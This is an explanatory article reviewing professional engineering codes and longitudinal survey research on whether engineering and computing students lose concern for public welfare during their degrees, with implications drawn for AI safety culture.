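# Why engineers disengage from the social consequences of their work, and what follows for AI safety culture

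## Engineers' duty to the public and what it means to disengage from it

Engineering ethics is the branch of professional ethics that covers what engineers owe the public, their employers and clients, and one another. Its central rule is to put public welfare first, and professional societies have written this into their codes of conduct. Public welfare means the safety, health and well-being of the people a technology affects, whether or not they use it or pay for it. For a bridge, this includes the family living underneath as well as the drivers who cross it.

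Engineers can accept that rule in principle and still work as if it did not apply to them. Disengagement means treating the social consequences of technical work as outside one's job, or as of little importance to it. Research on the subject grew after the sociologist Erin Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, reported that students at four US colleges cared less about public welfare as their engineering training went on. Later studies have only partly supported this finding. Disengagement now matters for AI as well because it might weaken a company's safety culture, the shared beliefs and practices that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when it competes with other goals.

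### The duty in the codes

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. The first canon of its code requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." The fourth requires them to act as faithful agents for employers and clients, but "paramount" means that the duty to the public comes first when the two conflict. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers may not otherwise reveal a client's information without consent, so anyone who goes outside the company needs to be fairly sure that the exception applies.

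When NSPE reviewed the codes of other engineering societies, it found that they usually rank public health and safety as the most fundamental obligation. All but a handful of the societies address disclosing concerns to authorities, but only about a third give guidance on sustainability or the environment.

Computing has two main codes of its own. Members of IEEE, the international society for electrical and electronics engineers, promise to hold public safety paramount, in nearly the same words as NSPE, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018), which replaced one from 1992, goes further. Under it, computing professionals have a duty to report signs of risk in a system and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing, though only after assessing the situation carefully. They should take "extraordinary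 care" with machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it frequently or not deploy it.

Students are supposed to learn about this duty before they graduate. ABET accredits engineering degrees in the United States, and its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) sets seven outcomes for every bachelor's program. The second covers design with public health, safety and welfare in mind. The fourth is an ability to recognize ethical responsibilities and make informed judgments that consider how engineering work affects society, the economy and the environment, including its effects worldwide. Because both outcomes describe abilities, a graduate can list the social effects of a design well enough to pass and attach no importance to any of them. An accredited degree is therefore weak evidence against disengagement.

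The ethics outcome for computing degrees is narrower. In ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026*, it mentions legal and ethical principles but not social effects, although programs must teach how computing affects individuals, organizations and society. In July 2026, ABET's computing commission proposed that programs also teach the responsible use of AI and drafted a definition of "professional responsibilities." A final decision is due in fall 2027, according to CSAB, ABET's member society for computing.

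Codes differ most in what happens to people who break them. Where the law regulates engineering as a profession, licensing boards can enforce many of the duties, as IEEE points out, and an engineer can lose the right to practice. People who write software or train machine learning models generally have no license. The United States tried to create one through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013. According to NCEES's announcement, the exam drew 81 candidates over its first five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. Under the enforcement procedures ACM had posted in 2022, it can admonish members, bar them from its conferences and publications, or at worst expel them, but expulsion doesn't stop them from working.

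Some engineers want to close this gap. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional licensure. Elizabeth Beckett, the president of NCEES, was more cautious in its *Licensure Exchange* (2026). She wrote that regulators should ask where emerging fields pose a public risk that the present system misses, but that this "does not mean licensing everything." In any case, the license's moral influence is easy to overrate. In the same issue, NCEES's chief executive, Davy McDowell, complained that most engineering students graduate without fully understanding what licensure is or why it matters.

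### Microethics and macroethics

Writers on engineering ethics distinguish microethics, which concerns an individual's conduct at work, from macroethics, which concerns the profession's collective effect on society. Face recognition software, which matches a photograph of a face against a store of known faces, raises both kinds of question. If an engineer discovers that a model makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, whether to put this in the test report is a microethical question, and the codes say the engineer should report it. Whether engineers should supply police with face recognition at all, and on what conditions, is a macroethical question. No single engineer can settle it, and one who writes honest test reports for thirty years may never address it.

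Schiff, Logevall and colleagues write in *Linking personal and professional social responsibility development to microethics and macroethics* (2020) that codes of ethics typically cover smaller-scale matters, such as conflicts of interest and honesty toward one's employer, and often leave out the profession's broader responsibilities. This criticism fits the NSPE code, which has detailed rules on commissions, credit and confidential information, better than it fits the computing codes. IEEE members commit to improving society's understanding of the implications of new technologies, "including intelligent systems," and ACM asks leaders to take special care of systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Still, these passages are vaguer than the rules on bribes, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

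The distinction affects how to interpret the research. An engineer who would never falsify a test result may think the police are none of an engineer's business, and would still look like a model professional in a survey about honesty at work.

### Five reasons for saying nothing

Silence alone is poor evidence of disengagement. An engineer might spend a year reducing the rate of false matches in a face-recognition model, then never mention to anyone that her company sells it to police departments. There is a clear concern she could raise, since a false match can lead police to suspect an innocent person. When the ACM code came out, Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* cited software that had matched members of Congress to criminals' mug shots.

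She may be disengaged, but she may also be unaware of the police contracts, think the harm unlikely or slight, worry about it but have no power to change anything, or have concluded after careful thought that the decision belongs to somebody else. Her behavior would look the same to an observer at the next desk in every case. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to ask her further questions or watch what she does when her circumstances change.

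| Why she says nothing | What she would answer | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the consequence | She did not know that police use the model. | Once told, she asks how they use it or raises it with her team. |
| Disagreement about how likely or bad it is | The use matters to her work, but she expects few errors, or thinks the crimes solved outweigh them. | She changes her mind when shown good evidence of wrongful arrests. |
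| Concern without power | The use matters and worries her, but an objection would achieve nothing or cost her the job. | She speaks up when given a safe channel, or joins colleagues who object together. |
| A considered view that others should decide | The use matters, and legislators or courts should rule on it, for reasons she can give. | She passes on error rates and known limits to the people deciding, and objects if nobody is. |
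| Disengagement | She knows about the use and could safely raise it, but it is no part of her job or hardly matters to it. | She does nothing when informed, and nothing when speaking up is safe. |

Real people are harder to classify, partly because disengagement can cause ignorance. An engineer who thinks customers are the sales team's concern has no reason to find out who they are. The ACM expects computing professionals to consider the potential impacts of their decisions on everyone affected, so some kinds of ignorance are themselves a failure. How an engineer responds once told about those impacts is therefore more informative than what she knew before.

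Lack of power needs careful treatment because individuals are easily blamed for it. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues that individual engineers, whatever their intentions, typically have little power to change corporate strategy, and that the most notable improvements have come from collective action by activists, tech workers, journalists and scholars. Similarly, a chapter on professional societies in the National Academy of Engineering's *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) notes that many think it unreasonable to expect engineers to be "moral heroes." If these views are right, much of the silence in companies has little to do with what engineers care about. Lack of power can also lead to disengagement over time. An engineer who has objected twice without effect may find it more comfortable to decide that the matter was never her responsibility.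 This kind of self-excuse overlaps with what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement.

Disengagement is hardest to distinguish from the considered view that others should decide, because an engineer in either position may say "that isn't for me to decide." There is a respectable argument for that view, since nobody elected engineers, and a company whose technical staff set policing policy would have its own problems. But an engineer who leaves the decision to legislators still has to tell them what she knows. Under the ACM code, she would also have to report to the appropriate parties any issue that might result in major risk. One useful way to distinguish the two is to ask whether she thinks she owes the decision-makers anything. If she has never wondered who they are, she is probably using the view as an excuse.

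Existing surveys measure only some of this. Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* reproduces questions in which respondents rate how important three things are to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. Respondents also rate how much they personally care about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping others in need. One advantage of these questions is that they concern importance in general, so an engineer who has never heard of the police contracts, or who doubts that they do harm, can still give high ratings. The phrase "successful career" is a problem, however, because a student who cares a great deal about ethics but has noticed that employers promote people for shipping products could honestly give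 a low rating. The personal questions avoid that problem but do not mention technology, so a low score on them could reflect a dislike of community work as easily as indifference to what one builds.

### Where differences come from, and which studies can show it

Suppose a survey found that engineers who build face recognition care less about public welfare than engineers who build hospital equipment. One explanation is that the face-recognition engineers learned to care less through professional socialization, the process by which newcomers take on a profession's values and habits while training for it. Cech stresses how much of this happens outside lectures, in internships, summer jobs, friendships and hallway conversations.

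Selection would produce the same gap without anybody learning anything, because the difference would come from who enters or leaves the group rather than from what happens inside it. Perhaps people who worried about the police turned the job down, or quit when the first contract arrived. Selection can also operate within a degree. If the most public-minded students switch to other subjects, the graduating class will look less concerned than the entering class even though no student has changed their mind. To avoid confusing selection with the effects of college, Schiff and colleagues separate the attitudes students bring with them from the professional attitudes that college might influence. The distinction matters in practice because better teaching does little about a gap that comes from hiring and resignations.

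A cross-sectional survey compares different people at one time, such as first-year and fourth-year students in the same spring. It is quick, can reach thousands of respondents, and shows whether groups differ. But it cannot show that anyone changed, because the fourth-years may have arrived with different views, or the classmates who disagreed with them may have left.

A panel study surveys the same people two or more times. It can show individual change because it compares each person's answers with their earlier ones, and this comparison removes much of the problem of selection. Some of the problem remains because the people who stop answering may differ from those who continue. Finding a change also doesn't establish what caused it. Students get four years older while they study engineering, and Cech lists roommates, campus life and classes outside engineering among the other things that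 might alter their beliefs. A panel that also follows students in other subjects can help separate the effects of engineering from those of growing up.

Only a controlled trial tests cause directly. Researchers assign people at random to a programming course with ethics lessons or to the same course without them, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the lessons caused the difference. That result applies only to those lessons, those students and the weeks or months during which researchers keep measuring. Nobody can assign eighteen-year-olds at random to become engineers, so no trial can establish whether an engineering education as a whole makes people disengage. And a trial that ends with a questionnaire measures what students are willing to write down. To learn whether the lessons would have mattered to the engineer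 with the face-recognition model, researchers would have to put students in a design review and see who brings up the police without being asked.

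## Studies that follow the same engineering students over time

Few researchers have tracked how individual engineering students' concern for public welfare changes during their degrees, and their results conflict. Cech's panel, which started in 2003, found a decline. A panel that started at four other universities in 2015 found none. In a third, almost as many students became more concerned as became less concerned. A fourth, at Georgia Tech, found a decline on one of three measures.

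### The decline at four Massachusetts colleges

Cech's data come from FuturePaths, a project that invited everyone who entered four colleges in 2003 to take part: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the public University of Massachusetts at Amherst (UMass), Olin College, which teaches only engineering, and Smith, a women's college. Participants answered a web survey each spring. For the 2010 paper, Cech used the 245 who began in engineering and stayed in it. Of these students, 36% were at MIT and about a fifth were at each of the other colleges. Women made up 43% of the sample.

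The declines she found can't be due to public-minded students leaving engineering, because all 245 students stayed. However, in *Disengaging or Disappearing?*, Bielefeldt (2017) found weak evidence at one university that such students leave engineering more often than others.

| How important is it? | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
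| To a successful career: understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| To a successful career: understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| To you personally: improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
| To you personally: being active in my community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
| To you personally: helping promote racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
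| To you personally: helping others in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |

"Later" means the third year for the career questions and the fourth year for the personal ones, so the largest falls took only two years. The ratings were still fairly high after these falls. On the five-point scale used for the career questions, the third-year average for the consequences of technology was 3.94, close to the second-highest answer.

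Scores fell most on the question about "how people use machines," which is also the hardest to interpret. It may seem central to a first-year student who hasn't chosen a specialty and irrelevant to a third-year who works on chemical processes. Among the personal questions, the one on racial understanding accounts for nearly half of the total decline. Scores barely changed on improving society, the question closest to what the codes of ethics mean by public welfare.

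The 2014 article draws on the same panel but has 326 students, 55% of them at MIT, and follows them until 18 months after graduation. Students' concern for public welfare again declined significantly during the degree. Cech found that it did not recover among those who took engineering jobs, and that the four colleges differed little in what their students believed. The financial crisis may have affected the last survey, since students who entered in 2003 and graduated on time answered it around the end of 2008, when new engineers might have had gloomy ideas about what makes a career successful. Whether concern recovers at work in ordinary times is an open question.

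### Did the engineering programs cause it?

The 2010 paper says that the programs' lack of emphasis on ethics is "causally related" to the decline. To test this, Cech asked students how important three things were to their program: ethical and social issues, a broad education in the humanities and social sciences, and the policy implications of engineering. She averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 4. First-year students gave their programs 2.94, just under "somewhat important." They rated the importance of foundations in math and science at 3.73.

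She then used regressions to estimate how closely each student's change in attitude followed the emphasis that student perceived, holding gender and college constant. The attitudes of students who saw more emphasis on ethics tended to fall less. The coefficient was 0.176 for the average of the three career questions and 0.221 for the social consciousness scale, which is the average of the four personal questions. Both coefficients were statistically significant.

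That is a real association, but it doesn't establish a cause. One weakness is that the analysis includes no students from other subjects.

The measure of emphasis is a bigger problem. Because the regressions hold the college constant, they mostly compare students who went through the same program but described it differently. A student who already cares about ethics may notice a lecture on it that another student forgets. Such differences in perception can be large. At one institution studied in *Social Responsibility Attitudes of First-Year Engineering Students and the Impact of Courses* (Bielefeldt and Canney, 2014), required first-year courses covered ethics and the social impact of engineering, yet 35% of the students said that no course had affected their views.

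Cech deliberately measured colleges' emphasis through students' perceptions, reasoning that a message from the faculty does nothing if students don't receive it. This is a sensible way to describe a college's climate, but it is a weaker test of cause, because students' own attitudes can influence both the emphasis they perceive and the beliefs they report. A better test would be whether students' beliefs weaken less at colleges that emphasize ethics more. The 2014 results are discouraging on this point, since the four colleges differed in emphasis but their students' beliefs hardly differed.

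Perceived emphasis also explains little. The models account for 4.4% of the variation in how far students' career ratings changed and 5.6% of the variation on the social consciousness scale, and those figures include the contribution of gender and college. For how people use machines, the measure that fell most steeply, the coefficient is −0.019 and the model explains none of the variation. If weak emphasis on ethics were lowering students' ratings, one would expect to see an effect on that measure.

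Surprisingly, students who thought their program's emphasis on ethics had shrunk by the third year ended up with higher social consciousness. Cech suggests that they noticed the neglect and resisted it. But the pattern could also arise without any resistance, because students who rated their program highly in the first year had more room to lower their rating, and they also tended to have higher social consciousness later.

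The 2014 article has the same limits. Students who rated their program's attention to ethical and social issues one point higher at the start scored about 0.26 to 0.35 points higher on each of the four belief measures later. In a separate model, Cech found that students who began one point higher in social consciousness were still 0.53 points higher at the later survey, so they already held much of what they believed at the end when they started. Perhaps for these reasons, the abstract describes program emphasis and students' commitments as "directly related" and leaves out the word "causally."

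### Students who moved in opposite directions

A group's average can stay about the same while individual students change a good deal. The engineering educators Angela Bielefeldt and Nathan Canney wrote a questionnaire of 50 statements about engineers' responsibility to help people and society, which students rate from 1 to 7. They gave it to students of mechanical, civil and environmental engineering at five institutions in September 2012, April 2013 and March 2014.

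The researchers then tested whether each student's attitudes had shifted by more than chance would explain. Over the eighteen months, scores fell for 23% of the 448 students in the panel, rose for 20% and did not change significantly for 57%.

A test at the usual 5% level picked out more than two in five students as having changed, when it would have picked out roughly one in twenty if nobody really had. Some of them may only have been in a better or worse mood the second time, which would shift many answers together, but the excess is too big to ignore. Engineering students do seem to change their views on social responsibility, but in both directions, so the changes nearly cancel out on average.

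Students whose scores fell had started with more positive attitudes than the rest. Part of this is a statistical effect, because people who score unusually high once tend to score closer to average the next time. These students were also more likely to have cut back on volunteering and less likely to say that courses had influenced them. It isn't clear which came first, since someone who loses interest in helping people will probably volunteer less. Gender, major and year of study made no significant difference, but the institution did. The panel covered only eighteen months, which takes a new student to the spring of the second year, so it cannot show the effect of a whole degree.

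### No decline at four other universities

*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating Cech's study. It surveyed 757 first-semester students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in fall 2015, and surveyed them again in fall 2017 and early 2019. Only 226 answered all three times. Brigham Young lost most of its participants, largely because many of its students leave on church missions of 18 or 24 months. As a result, Mines and Purdue supplied 177 of the 226.

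To check Cech's result directly, the team built a near-copy of her social consciousness scale and compared the 2015 and 2019 scores of the 278 students who answered it in both years. Their average score fell from 2.971 to 2.952, a change well within what chance would produce.

Their other measures mostly held steady or improved:

- Students rated the importance of seven considerations in engineering work, which the team took from ABET's accreditation criteria. Health and safety came first in every survey. The environment rose from sixth to fourth, and social considerations came last all three times.
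- More students came to disagree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. Their agreement that the first duty is to the public did not change significantly.
- More students also came to disagree that users bear complete responsibility for surprising and risky uses of new technology.
- On an eight-question test of ethical knowledge and judgment, the average score rose from 5.57 to 5.91.
- Total scores for moral disengagement were 48.7, 47.7 and 48.4 on a scale that runs from 24 to 120, although some of the subscales moved in opposite directions.

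The stable total for moral disengagement is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 24 statements are about things like stealing, teasing, fighting and copying a friend's homework, and none mentions technology. A student could reject every one and still think that the people affected by her designs are someone else's concern. The change in answers on risky technology may reflect news coverage rather than what professors taught. The question used social networking sites as its example, and students became noticeably more critical between 2017 and 2019, when those companies were in the news for mishandling personal data.

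The ranking of social considerations is less comforting than the other results, because a group can show no decline if its concern starts low and stays low. Howland and colleagues point out that "social" is vaguer than "health and safety," which may have lowered its ranking, but they also report finding no particularly strong commitment to public welfare among their students.

They also conclude that ethics teaching is having a positive effect. This claim has the same fault as Cech's, since the study had no comparison group. The students may have gained their third of a point on the ethics test partly because they had seen the questions before.

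In an earlier panel study, summarized in the same paper, whether students improved depended on what was measured. The study began with 3,914 engineering students at 18 institutions, and 450 of them answered again two years later. Those 450 reasoned about ethics at a higher level than before and volunteered more, but they had learned little more about engineering ethics and had become more likely to cheat.

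### A partial decline at Georgia Tech

Schiff, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development*, adapted Bielefeldt and Canney's questionnaire for students of any subject. They invited all 2,995 students about to enter Georgia Tech in 2017, and 845 responded that summer. Of these, 124 gave usable answers both then and in spring 2021, near graduation. Engineering majors made up 59% of the 124, so the results also reflect students in other subjects.

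Two of the three main scores barely moved. Personal social awareness went from 6.14 to 6.10 on the seven-point scale, and professional development, which covers professional skills and the habit of considering social factors, went from 6.39 to 6.40. But professional connectedness, which measures how far someone feels obliged to help people through their profession, dropped from 5.65 to 5.43. A drop that large would very rarely happen by chance. The score fell for 76 students and rose for 45.

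The researchers also asked students to divide ten stones among eight buckets representing career priorities. Salary gained 0.39 of a stone on average. Helping others gained 0.15, which was not significant. The stones added to salary must have come from other buckets, so by this measure students were not giving up helping others for higher pay. Students who will soon need to pay rent also have good reason to think more about salary than they did at eighteen. Still, Schiff and colleagues see the shift as a sign that salary is gaining ground relative to helping people. Together with the fall in connectedness, it is consistent with students keeping their values but expecting less from their jobs.

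These 124 students are about 4% of the entering class. The researchers checked whether background or early attitudes predicted who would drop out and found no major problem, though women were slightly more likely to stay. The second survey took place a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, when students had spent months away from classmates and some employers had stopped hiring.

### How far apart are the results?

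Cech's and Howland's findings seem to flatly contradict each other, so it helps to know how much they differ. Both teams published averages with standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. Judging whether a drop is large requires the standard deviation, which measures how much individual students vary around the average. For a simple sample, the standard deviation is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of people.

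Scores on the scale in Cech's 2014 article fell by 0.203 between the first year and the last, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The standard errors for the 326 students were 0.038 in the first year and 0.049 in the last. Multiplying each by √326 gives standard deviations of 0.69 and 0.88. Their root mean square is 0.79, and dividing 0.203 by that gives 0.26.

Howland and colleagues reported a standard error of 0.036 at both time points with 278 students, which gives a standard deviation of 0.60. Their drop of 0.019 is therefore 0.03 standard deviations, close to zero. The Georgia Tech team published its standard deviations, so converting its result only requires dividing the change by the standard deviation.

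| Panel and measure | Start | End | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cech, social consciousness | 2.940 | 2.737 | −0.203 | −0.26 |
| Howland and colleagues, social consciousness | 2.971 | 2.952 | −0.019 | −0.03 |
| Schiff and colleagues, professional connectedness | 5.65 | 5.43 | −0.22 | −0.31 |

The calculation for Cech assumes that all 326 students answered the questions both times, but some may not have. Her standard error grew by almost a third, which could mean that students' views became more varied or that fewer students answered later on. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.69, the later standard error would imply about 196 answers, and the drop would be 0.30 standard deviations. Under either assumption, the drop is between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation.

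A drop of a quarter of a standard deviation is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average fourth-year student would stand at about the 40th percentile of the first-year class. The average would fall by the same amount if four in five students lowered their answer to one of the four questions by one step. This change would be hard to notice in a classroom, but it could still matter across a whole profession, particularly if the decline continued.

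The two panels started with nearly equal scores and then diverged, and sampling error is unlikely to explain this. If students' early and late scores correlate at about 0.5, which is reasonable for attitudes measured a few years apart, the difference between the two panels' changes (0.184) is about three times its standard error. Even with no correlation, it would be more than twice its standard error.

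The text of Cech's 2010 paper describes a four-point scale for the personal questions, but its results table and her slides on the 2014 article show a five-point scale. Howland's team used four points. If Cech used five, the raw averages are not comparable and the similar starting scores are a coincidence. Comparing the drops in standard deviations would then be more reliable, because this measures each drop against the spread of scores on its own scale.

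### Why the panels might disagree

Differences between the colleges may explain the different results, but the evidence for this is weak. Cech's colleges were all in Massachusetts, and more than half of the students in the 2014 article went to MIT, whereas Howland's sample came mainly from Colorado and Indiana. The five-institution panel also found differences between institutions. But Cech found much the same beliefs at a public university, an elite institute, a women's college and an experimental engineering school, so it is hard to see why Purdue should be so different. There was also a drop at Georgia Tech, which, like Purdue, is a large public university with a strong engineering tradition.

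The students also belonged to different generations. Those who entered in 2015 had grown up with more public argument about technology than those who entered in 2003, and many of their teachers had tried in the years between to improve ethics courses. If that were enough to stop the decline, students who entered Georgia Tech in 2017 should have held steady as well, but they did so only on personal awareness, not on professional connectedness.

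Politics had a clearer effect. Howland's panel spanned the 2016 presidential election and an intense national debate about race, which the researchers suggest may have influenced some answers. The importance their students gave to racial understanding rose significantly, while in Cech's panel it fell more than any other personal rating. In Howland's panel, the rise in this item could have hidden declines in the other three.

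The rise in racial understanding probably hid only part of the declines in the other personal ratings. In Cech's 2010 paper, the three ratings other than racial understanding fell by an average of 0.16. If the same three had fallen that much in Howland's panel while the scale as a whole stayed flat, racial understanding would have had to rise by about 0.4 points. But the increase in Howland's panel was only moderately significant (p = 0.024), and a rise of 0.4 among more than 200 students would normally produce a far smaller p-value. A rise of 0.15 is more plausible, and would mean the other three ratings fell by an average of about 0.08, half as much as in Cech's paper.

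The Georgia Tech results are another reason not to give too much weight to politics as an explanation. Those students lived through the 2020 protests against police violence, yet their average score for personal social awareness was no higher in 2021 than in 2017.

Another possibility is that the later panels lost the students who disengaged. Someone who no longer cares about social responsibility has little reason to spend half an hour on a third questionnaire about it for a $10 gift card. Howland's team found that the students who dropped out of the study had the same average scores in 2015 as those who stayed, but this does not show whether they changed afterward. Cech's panel may have lost fewer such students, because FuturePaths was a broad study of how engineers develop and whether they stay in the field, and a student bored by ethics could have answered it for other reasons.

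Of the 757 students who began Howland's study, 479 are missing from the comparison of social consciousness. For the full group's decline to match the one Cech found, the missing students' scores would have had to fall by about 0.31 on average, or half a standard deviation. A decline that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible, and the published figures cannot rule it out.

The timing of the surveys probably doesn't explain why the results differ. Cech first surveyed her students in the spring, after months at college, while Howland's team surveyed theirs within weeks of arrival. If new students lose some idealism in their first semester, Howland's team should have found a bigger drop than Cech did.

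The remaining explanation, which may matter most, is that the studies asked different questions. Howland's team did not copy Cech's scale exactly. Cech asked about "being active in my community," while Howland's team asked about "volunteering in my community," and the top answer was "very important" in Cech's survey but "essential" in theirs. More importantly, none of the later panels repeated Cech's questions about a successful career, which had produced the two largest falls. Howland's result therefore contradicts only the smaller part of Cech's finding, and the larger part remains untested.

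The distinction between personal values and working life also fits the results from Georgia Tech, where students' awareness of social problems held up but their sense of obligation through their profession declined. A student may still want to help people but come to think that her job is the wrong place to do it. Howland's questions provide some evidence against this reading, since more students came to reject the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. But a student may agree with a principle and still expect it never to come up at work. On balance, engineering students seem more likely to revise their idea of the job than to stop caring about other people. No panel has yet asked the same students both sets of questions and followed them for long enough to be sure.

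Howland and colleagues are surveying their former students again as they enter jobs or graduate school, which would test Cech's finding that concern does not recover after college. In *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System*, Wilson and Bowen (2025) planned to replicate Cech's study by surveying engineering students every year from fall 2025 at five California State University campuses (Los Angeles, Long Beach, San Francisco, Northridge and Pomona). They planned to use her questions word for word, including the ones about a successful career. About half of the system's undergraduates receive federal grants for low-income students, and only about a fifth are white, so the study would also show whether her result holds outside the wealthier colleges she studied.

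The survey's results have not been published yet. *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism* (Wilson and Bowen, 2026), the team's next paper, is a theoretical argument against universities' ties to military contractors and contains no survey results. The survey will give students a summary of their college's links with those contractors. This could complicate the comparison with Cech, because students who read such a summary every year may think more about the uses of their work than they otherwise would. Students who started in fall 2025 will reach their fourth year in 2028–29, so a full comparison is at least two years away.

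## Surveys that compare engineers with others and with one another

Because the panels followed almost only engineering students, they cannot show whether engineers care less about public welfare than other people do, or whether a fall in their concern comes from engineering or from growing older. Surveys that include other students provide evidence against aging as the explanation. They also show that students in different fields already differ in the first days of college, so part of any gap between engineers and others must come from who enters engineering. There is less evidence that studying engineering itself lowers concern, and the best of it comes from people who started college in 1985.

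### Students in other subjects

In *Citizenship development and the American college student*, Sax (2004) analyzed answers from 12,376 students at 209 four-year colleges who took a national survey when they entered in 1985 and again in 1989 and 1994. At entry, 57.3% called helping others in difficulty a very important or essential goal in life. Four years later, 68.1% did. The share who wanted to influence social values rose from 27.6% to 45.9%, and the shares who wanted to join community action programs and to influence the political structure also rose.

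Growing four years older at college evidently did not make that generation care less. Unless students who entered in 2003 were very different, the scores of Cech's engineers should have risen with age alone.

After graduation, the share who valued helping others fell back to 60.8% by 1994, and the gains on the two political goals almost vanished. Cech found that concern did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs. If graduates of every subject become less concerned at that age, her finding is only weak evidence that engineering workplaces are responsible.

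Sax also looked for features of college that predicted students' commitment to these four goals nine years after entry. Her regressions controlled for students' commitment at entry, their earlier volunteering and their sex. Students became more committed if their classmates were committed, and less committed if they majored in engineering. Because the analysis measures change in commitment, it is the most direct evidence that engineering programs affect concern. But Sax gives no coefficient for engineering, and in a sample this large even a small effect can be statistically significant.

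Controlling for students' answers at eighteen doesn't completely remove selection, either. Two students may give the same answers at entry even though one is already losing interest in social questions, and that student may be more likely to choose engineering.

Alexander Astin's *What Matters in College?* (1993) had earlier reported a similar result. As Sax summarizes it, engineering majors became more materialistic and conservative, and less concerned about the larger society. Astin and Sax drew on the same national survey program, so their findings are not independent.

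The four goals also don't match public welfare very well. An engineer who would resign rather than approve an unsafe bridge might have no wish to influence the political structure. Sax found that majoring in engineering had no significant effect on volunteering after college or on the belief that one person can change society. The second result is a partial exception to Astin's results. Garibay (2020), in *Can Holland’s Person-Environment Fit Theory Produce Troubling Outcomes for Racial/Ethnic Underrepresented Students*, reports that Astin had found engineering students more likely to think that individuals cannot change society. Perhaps that effect faded after graduation.

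Other comparisons show only how groups differ at a given time, not how they change. In 2015, Garibay compared more than 6,100 undergraduates at the end of college. Those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) scored lower on social agency, meaning interest in improving society through social and political action, and gave less weight to working for social change in their careers. Some of that gap probably existed when they entered college. Garibay cites a 2007 study in which new students who planned to major in STEM were already less keen than others to become community leaders, follow politics or understand other countries.

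Garibay's 2020 paper measures change in 5,564 people who entered college in 2004, earned STEM degrees and were surveyed again in 2011. Social agency fell significantly among white graduates but not among Black, Latino and Native American graduates. Because everyone in the sample finished a STEM degree, students switching out of STEM cannot explain the fall. But without a comparison group of graduates from other subjects, we can't tell whether STEM contributed to it, particularly since social agency also declined after college in Sax's sample of graduates from all subjects.

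Only about a fifth of undergraduates at California State University are white. If the same racial difference holds among engineers, the new panel there may show a smaller decline than Cech found, even if the teaching is no better.

### Computing students at Georgia Tech

Computer science deserves separate attention because many people who build AI systems studied it. *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students* (Kreth, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) compared computer science students with students in other subjects at Georgia Tech. It used answers from 982 students at or near graduation between 2017 and 2021, of whom 184 had majored in computing. The questionnaire was the same one used in the university's panel study, with the same three scores on a seven-point scale.

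Computing majors scored below the average for all students on every measure. The gap was widest on professional connectedness, the sense of obligation to help people through one's profession, where computing majors averaged 4.84, compared with 5.28 for all students. Their average was still on the agreeing side of the scale's midpoint.

The next table shows how much higher students in other subjects scored than computing majors after the researchers controlled for sex, race and whether a student's parents had gone to college. The figures in parentheses are the differences divided by the standard deviation for all 982 students.

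| Subject, compared with computing | Personal social awareness | Professional development | Professional connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | +0.17 (0.23) | +0.10 (0.15) | +0.36 (0.37) |
| Other sciences | +0.43 (0.55) | +0.22 (0.34) | +0.79 (0.83) |
| Outside STEM | +0.14 (0.18) | −0.13 (−0.20) | +0.38 (0.40) |

Kreth and colleagues mark engineering's lead in professional development, and the non-STEM students' deficit, as significant at the 5% level, but their standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.07 for each. The differences in connectedness are solid.

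The engineers scored about the same as students outside STEM on connectedness and higher on professional development. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers as a group are unusually disengaged. They may conflict with Garibay's result partly because the surveys asked different questions. Engineers may often want to help people through their jobs but have no interest in political action. Georgia Tech is also an unusual place to study a subject outside STEM, and only about 150 such students answered.

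The gap between computing and engineering students at this university is a little larger than the fall in connectedness that the Georgia Tech panel found over four years (0.31 standard deviations). But Kreth and colleagues surveyed each student only once. They point out that the gap may reflect attitudes students already had when they chose a major, and the data cannot separate this from any effect of the computing program.

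Only 8.9% of the students contacted gave usable answers. A low response rate matters less for comparing majors than for estimating averages, as long as the same sort of person answers in each major. If public-minded engineers were more likely to respond than public-minded programmers, part of the gap would only reflect who answered.

A person's major is also a poor predictor of their attitudes. Major, sex, race and parents' education together account for under 12% of the variation in connectedness and about 6% in each of the other two scores.

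### Disciplines within engineering, and women and men

Engineering disciplines also differ from one another. Kreth and colleagues summarize earlier research in which environmental engineering students had the most positive attitudes to social responsibility and electrical and computer engineering students had the least positive. This is consistent with the low scores in computing, which is closely related to electrical and computer engineering.

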